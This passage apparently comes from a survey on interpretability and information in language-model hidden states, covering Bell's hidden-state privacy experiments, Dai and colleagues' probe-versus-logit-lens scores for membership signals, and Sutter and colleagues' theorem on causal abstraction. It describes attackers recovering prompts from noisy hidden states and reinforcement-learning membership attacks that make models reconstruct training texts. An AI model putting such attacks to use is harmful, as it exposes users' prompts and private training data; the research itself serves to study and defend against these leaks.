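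In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) split hidden states into two parts by how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each. For 200 or 2,000 text passages, depending on the model, Bell computed the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state h halfway through the model. The 128 leading eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ are the directions with the largest average squared gradients. Bell then deleted either these directions or everything else from h and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal next-token distribution, in nats.

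| Model | Width | 128 directions deleted | Only 128 directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

Deleting the sensitive directions barely changed Mistral's predictions, but deleting all the others severely degraded them. In the GPT-2 models, deleting the sensitive directions did more harm than deleting all the others.

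Exact mutual information would not reveal this difference, because both parts of Mistral's state almost certainly still identify the prompt. Bell's distances are consistent with this. In a model of width d, the distance from a state to its nearest alternative within the 128 directions was close to √(128/d) times the full distance, which is about what 128 random directions would give.

Bell also exchanged the two parts between 25 pairs of prompts in Mistral. Replacing the 128 sensitive directions in prompt A's state with prompt B's left A's most likely next token unchanged in 96% of cases. Replacing the rest of A's state instead reduced the divergence from B's prediction from 10.4 to 0.59 nats. This is stronger evidence than deletion, because deleting either part might change nothing if both held the same information. In the exchange, the two parts held conflicting information, and the output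 followed the larger part.

Sensitivity and use can differ because a gradient measures the effect of a small change of fixed size, while prompts may hardly differ along a sensitive direction. Suppose a model's output score is 10u + v, where u ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 across prompts and v from −3 to 3. The gradient is ten times larger for u than for v, but swapping the values of u between two prompts changes the score by at most 0.2, while swapping the values of v can change it by up to 6.

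Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about Mistral.

- *The parts have very different sizes.* Deleting 128 of 4,096 directions removes 3% of the space, while keeping only those directions removes 97%. In GPT-2 Small, 128 directions are 17% of the space. When Bell used 32 directions there, about 4%, deletion cost 2.28 nats and keeping only those directions cost 5.18, the same order as in Mistral. Size is not the whole explanation, because TinyLlama lost almost nothing when Bell deleted 6% of its directions.
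- *The estimated directions are unstable.* For Mistral, Bell found the 128 leading directions from 200 passages and checked them on 200 others. They accounted for 99% of the squared gradient on the first set and 7% on the second. Random directions would account for about 3%, so for new text this deletion is close to deleting arbitrary directions. The estimates for TinyLlama and Phi-2 used 2,000 passages and should be more reliable.
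- *A mathematical approximation predicts the opposite.* For small changes, the divergence is about half the squared change weighted by sensitivity, so deleting the most sensitive directions should be costly. Bell concludes that the deletion is too large for this approximation and that later layers compensate for it in the newer models.

The experiment is therefore evidence that Mistral can predict well without these 128 directions, but it does not establish that Mistral has one fixed set of directions for prediction and another for retaining information about the prompt.

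### Adding noise

If a model used only a small, separate part of what its state retains, adding noise to the state might hide the prompt without harming the prediction. Bell tested 1,536 Gaussian noise settings across five models. An attacker used the noisy state to try to pick the right prompt from 50,000 candidates.

In every setting where the best attacker succeeded at most half the time, the model kept its normal top prediction less than 20% of the time. It kept that prediction at least 10% of the time in only three of these settings, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

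The strength of the attacker mattered. One design confined the noise to 128 directions along which prompts differ a lot but predictions are less sensitive. On Mistral, an attacker who chose the nearest candidate succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that did similar damage to predictions. An attacker who knew the noise covariance Σ could instead rank each candidate state c by

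(z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c),

where z is the noisy state. This gives little weight to the noisy directions, and it succeeded every time, because the remaining directions were clean and still identified the prompt.

Bell also proved a bound. Let F be the matrix that measures the output's sensitivity to small changes in the state, and let K be the permitted divergence, so that ½ tr(FΣ) ≤ K. Then there is a change Δ with ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ² for which

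ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≥ ρ²d / 2K.

The left side measures how easily an attacker can detect Δ through the noise. The bound grows with the width d because the noise budget is split among d directions, so at least one of them gets no more than an average share. But Δ need not be the difference between two real prompts, so, as Bell acknowledges, the theorem does not explain why all 1,536 settings failed.

None of these settings separated prediction from identification, but that doesn't show that the model uses every detail of the prompt. Picking one of 50,000 candidates takes only 15.6 bits, whereas 32 tokens of English contain over 100 bits by Magarshak's estimate, so a state could lose most of the prompt's details and still fail the privacy test.

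Other designs might succeed where Gaussian noise fails. Bell trained a small transformer whose output layer reads only a narrow part of the state, while a wider part serves as memory. With noise added, the model met both requirements, but its prediction loss was at least 1.57 nats higher than that of an ordinary model with about the same number of parameters.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own readout

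Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, gave separate scores to information that a probe can decode and information that the model's own output layer can read. They studied membership signals, differences in how a model treats texts that were in its training data (members) and texts that were not. At each layer ℓ, they measured how well the hidden state predicts the next token of a reference solution to a mathematics problem:

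D(ℓ) = L₀ − L_probe(ℓ),

U(ℓ) = L₀ − L_lens(ℓ).

L₀ is the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token. L_probe is the loss of a trained linear probe on held-out problems, so D, the decodable score, estimates usable information for linear predictors. L_lens is the loss when the model's final normalisation and output matrix are applied directly to layer ℓ, a method called the logit lens. Dai and colleagues call U the used score.

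The name "used score" is too strong for middle layers, because the model never applies its output matrix there. If layer 10 rotated its hidden state and layer 11 undid the rotation, the model's output and the decodable score would stay the same, but the used score at layer 10 could fall sharply. Dai and colleagues found that the used score (U) was below zero in early layers, where the decodable score (D) was already positive. They attribute part of this gap to the mismatch in coordinates between those layers and the output matrix, so they focus on how training changes the scores.

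Ordinary fine-tuning on the members' solutions raised both scores more for members than for non-members. Two membership attacks that use reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct training texts lowered the used score overall, but less for members. With one attack, the change in the used score at the last layer differed between members and non-members by 0.18 nats on one set of problems and 0.20 on another. The decodable score showed no comparable difference.

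To locate this effect, they exchanged hidden states between the model before and after the attack, which, unlike computing the two scores, is an intervention. They traced the effect's origin to between layers 8 and 20 on one problem set, but could establish only that it arose after layer 8 on the other.

In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and ignored the reference solutions. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. Yet in the deep layers, the change in the decodable score differed between the groups by only 0.002 nats, and the change in the used score by only 0.028 nats. Both scores concern the text of the reference solution, so they can miss changes in the solutions the model writes itself.

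### When a causal test can match any algorithm

Interventions can also give trivial results. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable's value with its value from another input, converts the result back into a hidden state and runs the remaining layers. The match is perfect if the network's output is always what the algorithm would produce after the same change.

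Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer is injective on those inputs.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
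- The network solves the task.

The two-bit network from the start of this section shows how such a match arises. It holds (B1, B2) and outputs B1. Consider an algorithm that first computes V = B1 XOR B2 and then outputs V XOR B2. It also returns B1, but by a detour that the network does not take. Now use the map

φ(B1, B2) = (B1 XOR B2, B2).

If we replace V with a value V′ from another input and invert the map, the first bit becomes V′ XOR B2. The network outputs this bit, which matches the algorithm's output exactly, but the map performs both XOR operations. No rotation of the two coordinates could do the same, because the new first coordinate would be a linear function of the other input's bits, and no threshold on a linear function computes XOR.

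The general proof relies on the same freedom. Each hidden state identifies its input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables for that input and store them in chosen coordinates, using the spare coordinates to encode the input. Transferring a value usually creates a combination of coordinate values that no normal input produces, so the inverse map can send that combination to any hidden state that leads to the required output.

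Injectivity makes the test easier to pass, because if a layer gave the same activations to two inputs for which a variable should take different values, no map could recover that variable from them. Sutter and colleagues proved injectivity for a transformer's complete layers at random initialisation and conjectured it for a single position. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers the single-position case.

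Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. When the map was an eight-layer invertible network, the largest model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Non-linear maps also gave perfect matches for untrained models of every size, although those models cannot do the task.

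The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In a separate task with a small network, one of the proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map.

The usual reply is to restrict the map, and Sutter and colleagues agree that some restriction is necessary. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly, and comparing maps of different complexity otherwise. The result then depends on the restriction, just as a probe's result depends on its predictor family, so the restriction needs a justification other than the good match it produces. One possible justification for linear maps is that a transformer's next layer can select a linearly encoded variable in one step.

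In the largest Pythia model, the match with linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, which makes it more informative than a match that is perfect from the start. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Testing an untrained network can help check for this too.

Another check is to test the map on new inputs. The non-linear map's match was poor when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. It had learned to produce the right answers for particular names, whereas the proposed algorithm works for any pair of names.
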